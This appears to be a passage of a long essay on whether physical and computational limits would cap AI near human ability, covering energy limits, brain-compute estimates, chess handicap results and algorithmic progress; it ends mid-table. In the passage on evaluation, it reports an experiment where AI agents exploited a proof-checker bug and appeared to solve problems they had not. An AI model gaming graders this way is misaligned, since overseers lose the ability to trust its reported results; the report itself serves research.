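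Chips performed about 10¹³ FLOP per joule when the note came out in March 2025. The limit is three million times higher, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude. The guess of 10 erasures per FLOP doesn't matter much, because even 100 would leave a gap of 5.5 orders of magnitude. Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle use even less energy. Engineers disagree about whether anyone can build a practical one.

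### The brain on the same scale

To place the brain on this scale, we need to know how much computing it would take to match what it does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. One adds up the computing needed to model the brain's cells and connections. Another starts with the computing AI needs to imitate part of the brain, such as part of the visual system, and scales it up to the whole brain. A third calculates an upper limit from the brain's energy supply and Landauer's limit. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough, finds estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

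The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second. The table shows how efficient a chip would have to be to match the brain using the same power.

| | FLOP per joule | Distance below the Landauer figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in early 2025 | 10¹³ | 3,000,000 times |
| Brain, if 10¹³ FLOP per second is enough | 5 × 10¹¹ | 60,000,000 times |
| Brain, if 10¹⁵ is enough | 5 × 10¹³ | 600,000 times |
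| Brain, if it takes 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 6,000 times |
| Landauer's limit, at 10 erasures per FLOP | 3 × 10¹⁹ | none |

On the middle estimate, chips in early 2025 were about a fifth as efficient as the brain, and a chip at the physical limit could do the work of 600,000 brains using the power of one. That number varies greatly across Carlsmith's range, but even at the upper end of the range, the chip could do the work of 6,000 brains.

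The AI researcher Tim Dettmers disputes the range. According to *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"*, he puts the brain at 10²¹ FLOP per second and thinks even that is too low. At that figure, no ordinary chip could match the brain on 20 watts, because it would need 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, which is above the limit in the table. Carlsmith considers a requirement that high unlikely, but he warns that neuroscientists have no consensus and that he is not a neuroscientist. Carlsmith's figures also assume that the machine has enough memory, can move data quickly enough, and runs the right software, which may be very hard to create.

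### Chips, energy and software

Forethought separately estimates how much effective compute could grow from better chips, more chips and better software. It calls the work a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

Better chips could add about 6 orders of magnitude if they approached Landauer's limit. Epoch AI estimates that present kinds of chip could provide only about 2 of these, a factor of 200. The rest would need new technology.

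Forethought treats energy as the limit on the number of chips. It calculates that AI chips were using between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity and supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold. It then estimates that solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000 times. Multiplied together, these increases give a factor of 300,000, which Forethought counts as about 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's energy would add another 9 orders of magnitude. But supplying 3,000 times today's energy would presumably require covering much of the planet with solar panels, so this is an estimate of what is physically possible rather than what anyone is likely to build.

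The software estimate, about 12 orders of magnitude, has the weakest support of the three. Forethought estimates that a person uses 10²⁴ FLOP to learn over a lifetime, which equals about 30 years of a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. It guesses that training GPT-6, then a future OpenAI model, would take 10²⁹ FLOP, or 100,000 times as much. If each of the model's computations were as useful as one of the brain's, software could improve by 5 orders of magnitude before it learned as efficiently as a person.

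Drawing on an estimate by Davidson and Houlden, Forethought then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for software that learns better than people do. Human learning leaves room for improvement because people spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they see and hear teaches them little, and their brains had to evolve within the limits of what a body could carry and feed. This brings the total to 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

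No training run of 10²⁹ FLOP is publicly known. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though developers may have carried out larger ones that outsiders can't estimate. Grok 4's training compute is 500 times that of a human lifetime of learning, so the first part of the sum falls from 5 orders of magnitude to 2.7. Adding the same 4 to 10 gives a range of 6.7 to 12.7, with a midpoint of 9.7, so the software figure drops from 12 to about 10. Epoch estimates that the compute used to train leading language models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁹ FLOP would come a little over three years after Grok 4.

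But the method assumes that the trained model has about human ability, and Grok 4 doesn't match people at everything. If it learned less than a person from 500 times the compute, its software is more than 500 times less efficient, and nobody knows by how much. The other part of the estimate is even less certain, because Davidson and Houlden mainly asked people to guess how large the possible gains might be, and they regard such estimates as especially speculative. Even so, the bottom of the revised range is a factor of five million, so anyone who argues that the ceiling is near human ability would have to explain why almost none of that gain is achievable.

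### Is the brain already close to the limit?

In his essay *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the best possible energy efficiency for a device of its size. If he is right, an AI that reaches human level on hardware as good as the brain could not improve much further through better chips.

Cannell argues that a bit stored with only the Landauer minimum of energy is useless, because random heat flips it almost half the time. Reliable bits need up to fifty times more energy. He treats every nanometre of wire as a separate device that uses this much energy when a signal passes through, and brains consist mostly of wiring. He treats each synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, as an analogue multiplier, which needs many charged particles to give a precise answer. He estimates that the minimum power needed is up to about a watt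 for the wiring and the same for the synapses, compared with about 10 watts for the whole brain.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes each of these steps. A computer does need extra energy to store a bit reliably, but it can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Physics sets no minimum energy for moving information, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Physics also doesn't require arithmetic to be analogue. Cannell allows about 6,000 electronvolts of energy for multiplying two 8-bit numbers, while the minimum for doing it digitally is less than 0.32. This factor of almost 19,000 explains most of the difference between Cannell's estimate and the one in the table.

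Cannell replied in the comments that he had meant conventional computers, the only kind people know how to build, and agreed that he should have made this clearer. His claim is therefore about engineering rather than physics, and whether it holds depends on what future engineers or AIs invent.

The argument led to a contest, partly funded by Cannell, with small cash prizes for the best technical contributions. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reproduces a winning calculation that 100 metres of a commercially available coaxial cable would lose about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Cannell had given about 10 as the theoretical minimum. Steven Byrnes, another winner, rejected the idea that a wire is a row of separate bits. When the voltage at one end of a short wire rises, it rises almost simultaneously along the whole wire, so nothing has to copy a bit from one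 nanometre to the next. The organiser, who had previously given a talk on Cannell's view, became "much more skeptical" of it and thought Cannell's model of wires was probably invalid, but still found many of his points about computer design sensible. The organiser judged the contest as a layman, and none of this work has been peer reviewed, but the cable is still hard to reconcile with Cannell's minimum.

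Even if Cannell were right about hardware, that would add little to the argument that physical limits would keep AI from outcompeting humans. His essay leaves software aside, and he describes his separate case that the brain's software is efficient as "softer and less quantitative". A machine can also use more power than the brain's 20 watts. In the discussion of *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, one participant assumed that each human-level AI would need 20 kilowatts, a thousand times what a brain uses, and calculated that 5 terawatts, slightly more than the world's current supply, would run 250 million of them. Cannell himself expects AI progress to be smooth but "crazy transformative", reaching a singularity around 2048. His essay is a better argument against the idea it was written to oppose, that an AI could rewrite itself overnight on ordinary chips and become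 vastly superhuman, than against AI overtaking people.

### What extra compute would buy

None of these orders of magnitude measures ability. In *From AGI to ASI*, a paper written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective compute is growing about tenfold a year. They say ability might grow in proportion to effective compute, by only a fixed amount for each tenfold increase, or at some rate in between. In theory, a program could keep getting more intelligent by searching through more possibilities, but further gains of the same size would soon need an impossible amount of compute. Chess programs avoid this by learning which moves are worth considering. But such shortcuts can also limit how good a system ultimately gets, so more compute may stop helping until somebody finds a better method.

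*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* cites a rough estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that a million times more effective compute might provide a thousand times as many copies of an AI, each thinking four times faster and significantly more capable. The extra copies and speed account for a factor of 4,000, which leaves a factor of 250 for making each copy more capable. If the AIs began as good as the top human experts, they would end up ahead of those experts by about three times the gap between a top expert and a median one.

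At this rate, a million times more compute moves each AI only three expert-sized steps, but that still puts the ceiling well above the best humans. If every tenfold increase kept adding half a step, the revised software estimate of 9.7 orders of magnitude would put the ceiling nearly five steps above the top experts, and the low estimate of 6.7 would put it more than three steps above them. Greenblatt's numbers are a guess, and returns could diminish faster. But the ceiling would be at human level only if extra compute became almost useless just as AI caught up with people.

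### Whether intelligence has an upper bound

The physical limits above restrict how much computing a system can do, but intelligence itself might also have a maximum that no amount of computing could raise. Hutter (2012) considers this possibility in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, where he defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. His measure is a score between 0 and 1 that averages an agent's performance over every environment a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler ones. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No real computer can run AIXI, but computers can run increasingly close approximations of it.

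On this definition, intelligence has an upper bound. In a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, anyone could learn a perfect strategy, and a faster or larger machine couldn't play any better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every line of play would take so much computing that programs can only approximate it. Hutter thinks the real world is vastly richer than chess, which leaves more room for improvement, though not necessarily unlimited room.

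The score is a poor guide to how much an improvement matters. Hutter points out that a program whose score rises steadily towards a maximum of 1 never appears to explode, but if we measure its intelligence as 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score, the same progress goes to infinity. He finds the original scale more natural, but adds that among very capable agents, a tiny advantage in score might still decide which of them survived or held power, as a split second can decide a race.

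The argument from limits depends on how close humans are to the top of the scale, and Hutter doesn't know. He says he can't rule out that we are already near it, in which case a machine with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than us but still comprehensible. He doubts this because humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, in ways that go beyond speed, and he sees no good argument that this progression ends with us. As Ord observes, self-improvement may also stop well below any such maximum.

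### A ceiling just above human level

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson respond to the suggestion that AI might reach its ceiling soon after it catches up with people. They accept that a ceiling exists, since a fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite number of different programs, and they call its height a very difficult question. But they see no good reason to expect it to be only slightly above the first AI that can replace human researchers. They say humans are presumably just the first animals on Earth intelligent enough for science and engineering, not the most intelligent possible. People differ widely in ability, and humanity continues to gain from a larger population, more specialisation and cultural change. An AI able to replace researchers will probably also have used far more compute in training than a person uses while growing up, which suggests its training could become more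 efficient.

Part of this reply rests only on an absence of evidence. It treats the ceiling as equally likely to fall in any of the ten orders of magnitude of effective compute above human level, which is reasonable only if nothing ties the ceiling to human ability. A ceiling in the lowest order of magnitude would then be an unlucky coincidence, with a 10% chance. If something does tie the ceiling to human ability, the ten possibilities aren't equally likely, and we lack a reason to favour the lowest one only because we haven't looked hard enough.

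The point about evolution is stronger because it explains why human ability should have no special place on the scale. Chalmers made a similar argument. The differences between people are evidence that the average person is not at a limit, but they show nothing about what lies above the best people. The point about training compute could support either side. An AI that needs hundreds of times more computing than a child may have plenty of room to improve, or its method of learning may never be as good as the child's.

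### Barriers that might come first

Forethought says progress could slow long before it reaches any physical limit, because of diminishing returns, regulation or other causes. A more cautious version of its calculation would allow 2 orders of magnitude for better chips of the present kind, 2 for giving AI a hundred times its current share of existing electricity, and 4 for software, which is the lowest estimate for improving on human learning. That totals 8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of a hundred million, with no new physics and no new power stations. A sceptic who expects AI to stop near human level therefore has to assume that some obstacle would prevent it from using most of even this smaller amount.

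Genewein and colleagues list seven obstacles that might slow AI down or stop it after it reaches roughly the level of a median person. They do not claim to know which of them will matter. Four have no particular connection with human ability:

- The money, chips and energy needed for further growth might become too expensive.
- Research might get harder faster than AI researchers can make up for it.
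- Neural networks might turn out to be the wrong method.
- Governments or the public might force a slowdown, although competition between companies and countries would push the other way.

Any of these limits could stop AI below human level or far above it, depending on when it took effect. Engineers also face a more ordinary version of the first limit. In a very large system, moving data between chips and memory can take longer than the calculations, so adding chips helps less and less.

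The other three barriers come from AI's dependence on people. The first is a shortage of good data, which developers might overcome with simulations or with material that AI systems generate and check. The second, which Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier, is that today's models learn mainly from concepts humans have already formed and may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues ask what would happen if a modern model were trained on an equally large body of text that contained only the science from before Newton. The model seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. The third barrier is that new concepts would need testing against the physical world, at the speed of real experiments.

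There is already some evidence of AI going beyond what humans have written. Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and hundreds of other mathematical manuscripts that AI systems have produced. If these results hold up, they show that models can make mathematical discoveries that no person had made. They don't settle whether a model can invent a basic concept such as force, because an AI can prove a new theorem using concepts it learned from humans.

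The last barrier is evaluation. An AI needs some way to tell whether a change has made it better, and people cannot judge this once its work is beyond human understanding. Automatic graders have faults that a capable system may exploit. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. When the problems became too hard, one agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick and appeared to be solving problems they had not solved. Some agents objected, tried to warn the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating.

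Despite these barriers, Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI will level off at or near human intelligence, at least if we count groups of AIs working together. Digital systems can run faster, remember more, copy themselves exactly and share what they have learned. These advantages make it plausible that groups of AIs would outperform groups of people, but they don't show that a single AI would be much more intelligent than a person. The abstraction barrier, for example, might keep each AI near human level while a large enough group still exceeded that level.

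Games are the clearest case of an AI passing human level without people to learn from or to judge it. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and it could keep improving after no human could follow its play because the rules always determined who had won. Management has no rules that determine whether a decision was good, and Reed's point about the lack of material to practise on also applies, so a ceiling near human ability is more plausible in management than in chess.

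## What a fixed amount of computing power can do

A limit on compute restricts how many operations an AI can perform, but the software determines what those operations achieve. The same machine can lose to a strong human when running an old program and win when running a newer one. Chess has the best record of this because people can run programs of any age at any speed and score the results exactly.

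### Chess on old computers

IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 chips built only for chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the match as the point at which chess programs became superhuman. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 forum post, estimates how much hardware a better program would have needed. The test imitated slower machines by reducing the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a leading program of the 2010s, could examine. By this estimate, Stockfish would have matched Kasparov on a 100-megahertz desktop processor that went on sale in 1994.

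The same author corrected the figure a year later in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. The first estimate used a general measure of processor speed, while the second used the number of chess positions that old processors actually examined per second. By the new estimate, Stockfish needs a home computer from 1997. The best home-computer programs reached that level only in about 2006, so better software was worth roughly ten years of hardware progress.

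The follow-up also shows how playing strength falls as compute does. It gives strength as an Elo rating, the usual measure in chess. A player rated D points above an opponent has odds of 10^(D/400) to 1 of winning, counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 200 points gives odds of about 3 to 1, and a lead of 400 gives 10 to 1. The table applies this formula to Stockfish's measured ratings and Kasparov's rating of 2860.

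| Positions examined per move | Share of full compute | Elo rating | Odds against Kasparov |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | all | 3302 | 13 to 1 |
| 1.1 million | 1/16 | 3205 | 7 to 1 |
| 137,000 | 1/128 | 2977 | 2 to 1 |
| 68,000 | 1/256 | 2802 | 1 to 1.4 |
| 4,300 | 1/4,096 | 1903 | 1 to 250 |

Stockfish could lose more than 99% of its compute and still be the favourite. It loses 97 points from the first sixteenfold cut, but about 900 from a sixteenfold cut that starts at 68,000 positions. A limit on compute therefore has little effect on this program until the limit is very tight, and then the effect is severe. The posts' author similarly says that no program could play well on the slowest machines, and guesses that better chess software can never make up for more than a thousandfold shortage of compute.

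Ord points out that steady gains in Elo are exponential gains in odds. By the formula, if a program gains 50 points every year, its odds against a fixed opponent grow by a third each year. Ord thinks it is unclear whether progress in chess is better described as linear or exponential.

Stockfish's ratings come from games between programs, so they are only roughly comparable with human ratings, and the individual measurements fluctuate. The tests also gave Stockfish more memory than an old computer would have had. Programs built on neural networks lose more strength on old machines. Leela Chess Zero, a free program of this kind, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3000, and the oldest machines may be unable to run a large network at all.

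A bigger problem is that Stockfish 8's developers used modern computers to test changes, having versions of the program play each other thousands of times. The experiment shows that a 1997 computer could have run a program good enough to beat Kasparov, but not that anyone with only 1997 computers could have developed it. A self-improving AI with a fixed stock of chips would have to use them both to run the current system and to develop the next one.

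### Playing without looking ahead

Most chess programs use their compute to search, which means following possible moves and replies many steps ahead. Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained a neural network to play without searching. The network evaluates each legal move once and picks the one it rates highest. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster strength on that site. However, blitz games last only a few minutes, which favors a machine that answers at once.

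The network had learned from ten million games whose positions Stockfish had assessed, so much of the searching was done before it played its first game. AI systems commonly need a large amount of compute once, for training, and little for each later use. A limit on the compute for running a system may therefore have little effect on its ability if it has already been trained.

An early version of Leela shows the same thing on cheaper equipment. It played 44 very fast games against the grandmaster Andrew Tang, running on a mid-range gaming graphics card. According to Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero*, Tang took 4 of the 44 points, from one win and six draws. Leela was moving so quickly that Lichess estimated it would have avoided one of its blunders if it had spent a quarter of a second on the move.

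In the strategy game StarCraft II, players command armies in real time and can't see most of what their opponent is doing. A machine could win simply by giving orders faster than any human, so DeepMind limited its system AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds. AlphaStar first learned from records of human games and then practised against versions of itself. Vinyals and colleagues (2019) reported in *Nature* that, even with this limit, it reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three of the game's races and ranked above 99.8% of active players. This result puts AlphaStar among the best human players but doesn't show that it was better than the very best of them, and it might have done better without the limit.

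### Starting without a piece

In these examples the machine has less compute or fewer actions than it could use, but the two sides start from equal positions. In odds chess the start is unequal, because the stronger side removes one or more of its own pieces before the first move.

Leela's results at these handicaps have improved quickly. In March 2024 it gave the grandmaster David Navara a knight and lost 3–7 in a series of fast games, according to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*. At the time it used an ordinary network with a setting called contempt, which makes the program treat its opponent as weaker than itself and avoid quiet, drawish play. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports that volunteers later trained networks for particular handicaps, which were much stronger than contempt alone. By November 2024, one such network had beaten the grandmaster Aleksandr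 Lenderman at knight odds with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) compares this with the best earlier record against grandmasters, 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses by another program, Komodo Dragon.

The table gives the main results since then. Times are for each player, with the seconds added after every move.

| Missing piece | Opponents | Time | Leela's result |
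|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster, January 2025 | 60 min + 30 s | 1 win, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, grandmaster, 2025 | blitz | won 14–2 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | 3 min + 2 s | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, 2025 | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | 17 players rated 1900 to 2463, November 2025 | 90 min + 30 s | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
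| Two knights | Mostly juniors, November 2025 | 90 min + 30 s | 1 win, 3 draws, 1 loss |

The Nakamura scores come from Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster, runs the programs on his own computers, so he isn't a neutral observer, but the games took place online and many are public. Nakamura also drew a match in which Leela started without its queen, though that was bullet chess, where each side has only a minute or so.

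The November games are the best test of the group. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that the players met at a chess club, with prize money to make them try and organisers present to prevent cheating. Each player had an hour and a half plus extra time for every move. Leela started a rook down, moved at blitz speed and ran up to twelve games at once on a single graphics card, yet it scored 71%. Against titled players, from national master upwards, it won 9 games, drew 5 and lost 3. Many of the opponents were teenagers, whose ratings often lag behind their real strength, so if anything the result understates Leela's performance.

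Leela wins these games by creating and maintaining tension. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that this matters more than playing the objectively best moves, even if it means sacrificing another pawn or two and making the position worse still. Leela also avoids exchanging pieces. Kaufman points out that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4, since each even exchange makes the missing piece count for more. Having more pieces on the board gives the human more chances to go wrong. In Jerusalem, nobody won a rook-odds game with a Lichess accuracy score below 97%, and some players lost with 90% or more.

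Very little of this improvement came from extra compute. The network that played in Jerusalem was a year old, and the project had made its recent progress by changing how the program searches. Leela moved to a better graphics card between Nakamura's knight and rook matches, but Kaufman thinks this probably helped only modestly.

### When skill stops being enough

The handicap Leela can overcome depends on the opponent and how much time they have. For long games, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that an even match at rook odds requires an opponent rated about 2400, the level of an international master, the title below grandmaster. At knight odds, it requires a strong grandmaster, rated about 2600. At two-knight odds, a much larger handicap, the project suspects that an adult rated around 2000, a strong club player, would be an even match. That estimate rests on only five games, one of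 which ended when the computer crashed.

Game speed changes the answer a great deal. Top grandmasters, with an average rating of 2714, scored only about a quarter of the points against Leela in blitz at rook odds. By the project's estimates, the same players would be clear favourites in a long game. Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in the blitz games and like one rated 2321 in Jerusalem, almost 600 points lower. The two groups of opponents were very different, so the exact gap isn't reliable, but the direction is clear. Thinking time is also a resource, and with enough of it a good player can find the careful moves needed to win with an extra rook.

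A challenge in March 2026 came even closer to the limit, because Leela started without its queen and its opponent without only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so the organisers allowed slightly more time, three minutes plus a second per move. More than 400 games later, the only player to have finished ahead was Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, who won 20–14 after losing on his first day. The runner-up lost 25–32. Kaufman, who organised the challenge, expects Leela's results to get noticeably worse with every extra minute per game or second per move.

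Opponents can also learn. Xiong had practised against the full queen-odds version in bullet games and found that this helped. Benjamin won his first two games against Leela by keeping the pawns locked together, which creates closed positions that chess programs have long handled poorly. Later, when he was leading the match, he sometimes repeated moves to draw games in which he had the better position. Leela once avoided a draw by playing a weaker move, but it had too little material left to win. Benjamin won the match by one point.

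A side that starts a rook down would lose every game against perfect play, however well it played. Leela wins from this position only because its human opponents make mistakes. If they had been allowed to consult a chess program, they would have made almost none, and the extra rook would have been decisive. Skill can therefore make up for a shortage of resources only to the extent that the side with more resources uses its advantage badly. How badly people use an advantage varies between tasks, but even chess masters, who are experts at this one, lose fast games after starting a rook ahead.

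Someone who expects a shortage of resources to protect humans therefore has to say how large the shortage is, how large the difference in skill is, and how much time and help the humans will have.

### From games to other work

Games are the most favourable case for getting a lot out of little compute, because the rules never change, the result is beyond dispute, and practice takes few resources. By June 2024, according to VnExpress, Leela had played more than 2.5 billion games against itself, about a million a day. No company could negotiate that many contracts to find out which approach works. Ord doubts whether AI would improve without clear scoring, even with unlimited compute, and that doubt applies to most of the work people do.

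Some tasks also have a minimum hardware requirement that better software can't remove. *Measuring hardware overhang* gives the example of running a self-driving car on an Atari, a home computer and games machine of the 1970s and 1980s. The car has to process camera images quickly enough to avoid collisions, and the Atari has too little memory and is too slow. If human-level AI needed chips with far more memory than today's, no number of existing chips could run it.

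### How fast the compute requirement falls

For general AI systems, the nearest equivalent of the chess experiment is to choose a level of ability and measure how much compute developers need to train a model that reaches it. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of this amount. Their simple example is the ability of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, to predict the next piece of a text. The training time needed to match that ability fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, an average of about 2.5-fold a year.

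Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, reached a similar figure from a wider set of models. They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of text prediction and fitted a formula that separates the effects of model size, training data and the date. They found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, or fell about threefold a year.

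Later estimates are higher. A December 2025 paper from Epoch AI put the yearly fall in the computing power needed at about sixfold, with a range from 1 to 50. An analysis that month from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, put it at 16- to 60-fold. Both used scores that combine many tests of ability, such as mathematics and coding, while Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text. MIRI's figure describes how much less computing power later models need to match a level that an earlier model has already reached.

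These differences in method explain much of the disagreement. Training on worked solutions can make a model much better at mathematics while barely changing its prediction of ordinary text, so combined test scores reflect improvements that measures of text prediction miss. Test scores also rise when developers train models for the tests themselves. And a developer who is catching up can train a small model on the output of a larger one. The small model then looks very efficient because the estimate leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. MIRI's figure is therefore a better guide to how soon others can copy an ability than to how soon a laboratory with fixed compute could reach a new one. All the estimates are also less reliable because leading companies rarely publish how much compute they used.

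How much a laboratory could gain once its supply of chips stops growing depends heavily on which estimate is right. If the yearly gain stayed the same for three years, the laboratory's effective compute would rise 27-fold at Ho and colleagues' rate, 216-fold at Epoch's central estimate, and 4,000- to 216,000-fold at MIRI's rates. At the bottom of Epoch's range, it wouldn't rise at all. Even a 27-fold gain from software alone would be a large change, but developers achieved all of these rates while their compute was growing fast, and they might not keep them up without that growth.

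### Gains that need larger machines

Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested part of this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with and without the main inventions of 2012 to 2023. Those inventions accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, and others described in the literature added less than another tenfold. The total was therefore under a hundredfold, while estimates like Ho and colleagues' imply a gain of about 22,000-fold over the same period.

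Most of the missing gain depended on the size of the training run. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, replaced an older kind of network called the LSTM. Its advantage is modest in small training runs and grows as the runs get larger. Once Gundlach and colleagues allowed for this, they could explain a gain of about 7,000-fold, most of it from the switch to the transformer. They conclude that progress for small models has been far slower than people had assumed.

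This weakens the comparison with chess. Stockfish 8 made an old home computer much stronger at chess, but much of the recent progress in language models would do little for anyone with a small computer. The effect of a limit therefore depends on where it is set. Limiting computing power to its 2012 level would have denied researchers most of the benefit of the transformer. A limit at today's level would preserve that benefit, because today's largest training runs are already big enough, but researchers might never discover or benefit from the next invention that needs a larger run. Cunningham and colleagues also note that progress in algorithms has historically depended on growing compute.

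Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) turned this dependence into a forecast in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Compute and METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, had both grown at steady rates since 2019. The paper assumes that better algorithms come from spending more compute on research, which implies that the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Under OpenAI's projections of its compute growth, AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability about seven years later than if the past trend continued.

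If compute stopped growing, the same proportionality would also end steady growth in the time horizon. Here a limit on compute comes closest to fixing a level of ability. But the forecast assumes that research cannot keep up its pace without more compute, which rules out an explosion driven by software alone. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates pointed to opposite conclusions about whether that assumption holds.

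## Tasks in which more intelligence stops helping

Step 2 of the argument from limits could be true even if AI becomes far more intelligent than people. Humans and AI compete at particular tasks, such as developing a drug or predicting an election. At some of these, the best possible performance may be only slightly better than what skilled people already achieve, so extra intelligence would help little. AI Impacts points out that if humans were close to the best possible performance at many skills, perhaps with help from AI built for single tasks, they might not be at much of a disadvantage. This version of step 2 is harder to dismiss than the others because it doesn't require AI to stop improving.

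In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) describe two kinds of task in which an AI could do little better than humans. Some are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses. Others are so hard that even an AI with unlimited computing power would do them badly. More intelligence can fail to help with a hard task because nobody can predict the outcome, because the answer depends on slow experiments, or because the AI started from a position it could not win.

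### Outcomes that nobody can predict

In a chaotic system such as the weather, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Forecasters can simulate the weather fairly well for a few days, but Heninger and Johnson say that after about ten days the simulations do worse than a guess based on the area's past climate.

More precise measurement helps only a little in predicting a game of pinball. According to AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, the uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the table's disks, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as a disk after 12 bounces. Nobody can launch a ball more precisely than that, so no player, however intelligent, could predict more than about 12 bounces. A player who knew the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three, so measuring a million times more precisely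 adds only about nine.

Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable too. This could make people harder to manipulate, because manipulation is easier when you can predict how someone will respond. But they say nobody yet knows how strongly chaos in single nerve cells affects the brain as a whole.

An AI can often get around this kind of limit, because averages may be predictable even when particular events are not. For example, anyone with the weather records can work out how often it rains in a given month, even though nobody can predict whether it will rain on a particular day next year. Heninger and Johnson add that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed, although in some chaotic systems even the averages change unpredictably.

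In a forum discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, one commenter argues that the better you can control outcomes, the less you need accurate long-range forecasts. The owner of a stadium with a roof, for example, doesn't need to know next month's weather.

Chaos also limits both AIs and humans. If neither can predict next month's weather, something else decides the competition. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* similarly concludes that chaos limits what an AI could do without preventing it from outsmarting people. Chaos supports step 2 only when success depends on the unpredictable details and nobody can control or prepare for them.

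### Answers that have to wait for experiments

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that experiments limit how fast even a superintelligence could learn about the physical world. Luuk points out that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012, and that drug researchers may need weeks to make a new compound, months to test whether it is toxic and years to run clinical trials. Luuk also offers a mathematical model of how much intelligence can speed up a search.

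In the model, a researcher has a pool of hypotheses and tests them one at a time. A fraction r of them are productive, which means that testing them leads to an improvement. The researcher's intelligence, β, is a number between 0 and 1. With probability β, the researcher picks the best hypothesis in the pool, which is sure to be productive. Otherwise the researcher picks at random and succeeds with probability r. The chance that a test succeeds is therefore:

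β + (1 − β)r

To find how much sooner a better chooser can expect to find a productive hypothesis, Luuk divides its chance by that of a worse one:

speed-up = [β₁ + (1 − β₁)r] / [β₂ + (1 − β₂)r]

In his main comparison, β is 0.9 for the better chooser and 0.1 for the ordinary one. The better chooser is 1.7 times as fast if half the hypotheses are productive, 6.2 times as fast if one in twenty is, and 8.3 times as fast if one in a hundred is. As productive hypotheses become rarer, the speed-up approaches 0.9/0.1, or 9, but never exceeds it.

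Luuk then simulated whole searches in which some hypotheses became testable only after the researcher had confirmed others. He ran each kind of search 100 times, and some included useless hypotheses, or duds. The table gives the average time each chooser took to make every improvement available to it. A fast test takes 1 unit of time and a slow one takes 100.

| Search | Ordinary (β = 0.1) | Better (β = 0.9) | Perfect (β = 1) | Better chooser's speed-up |
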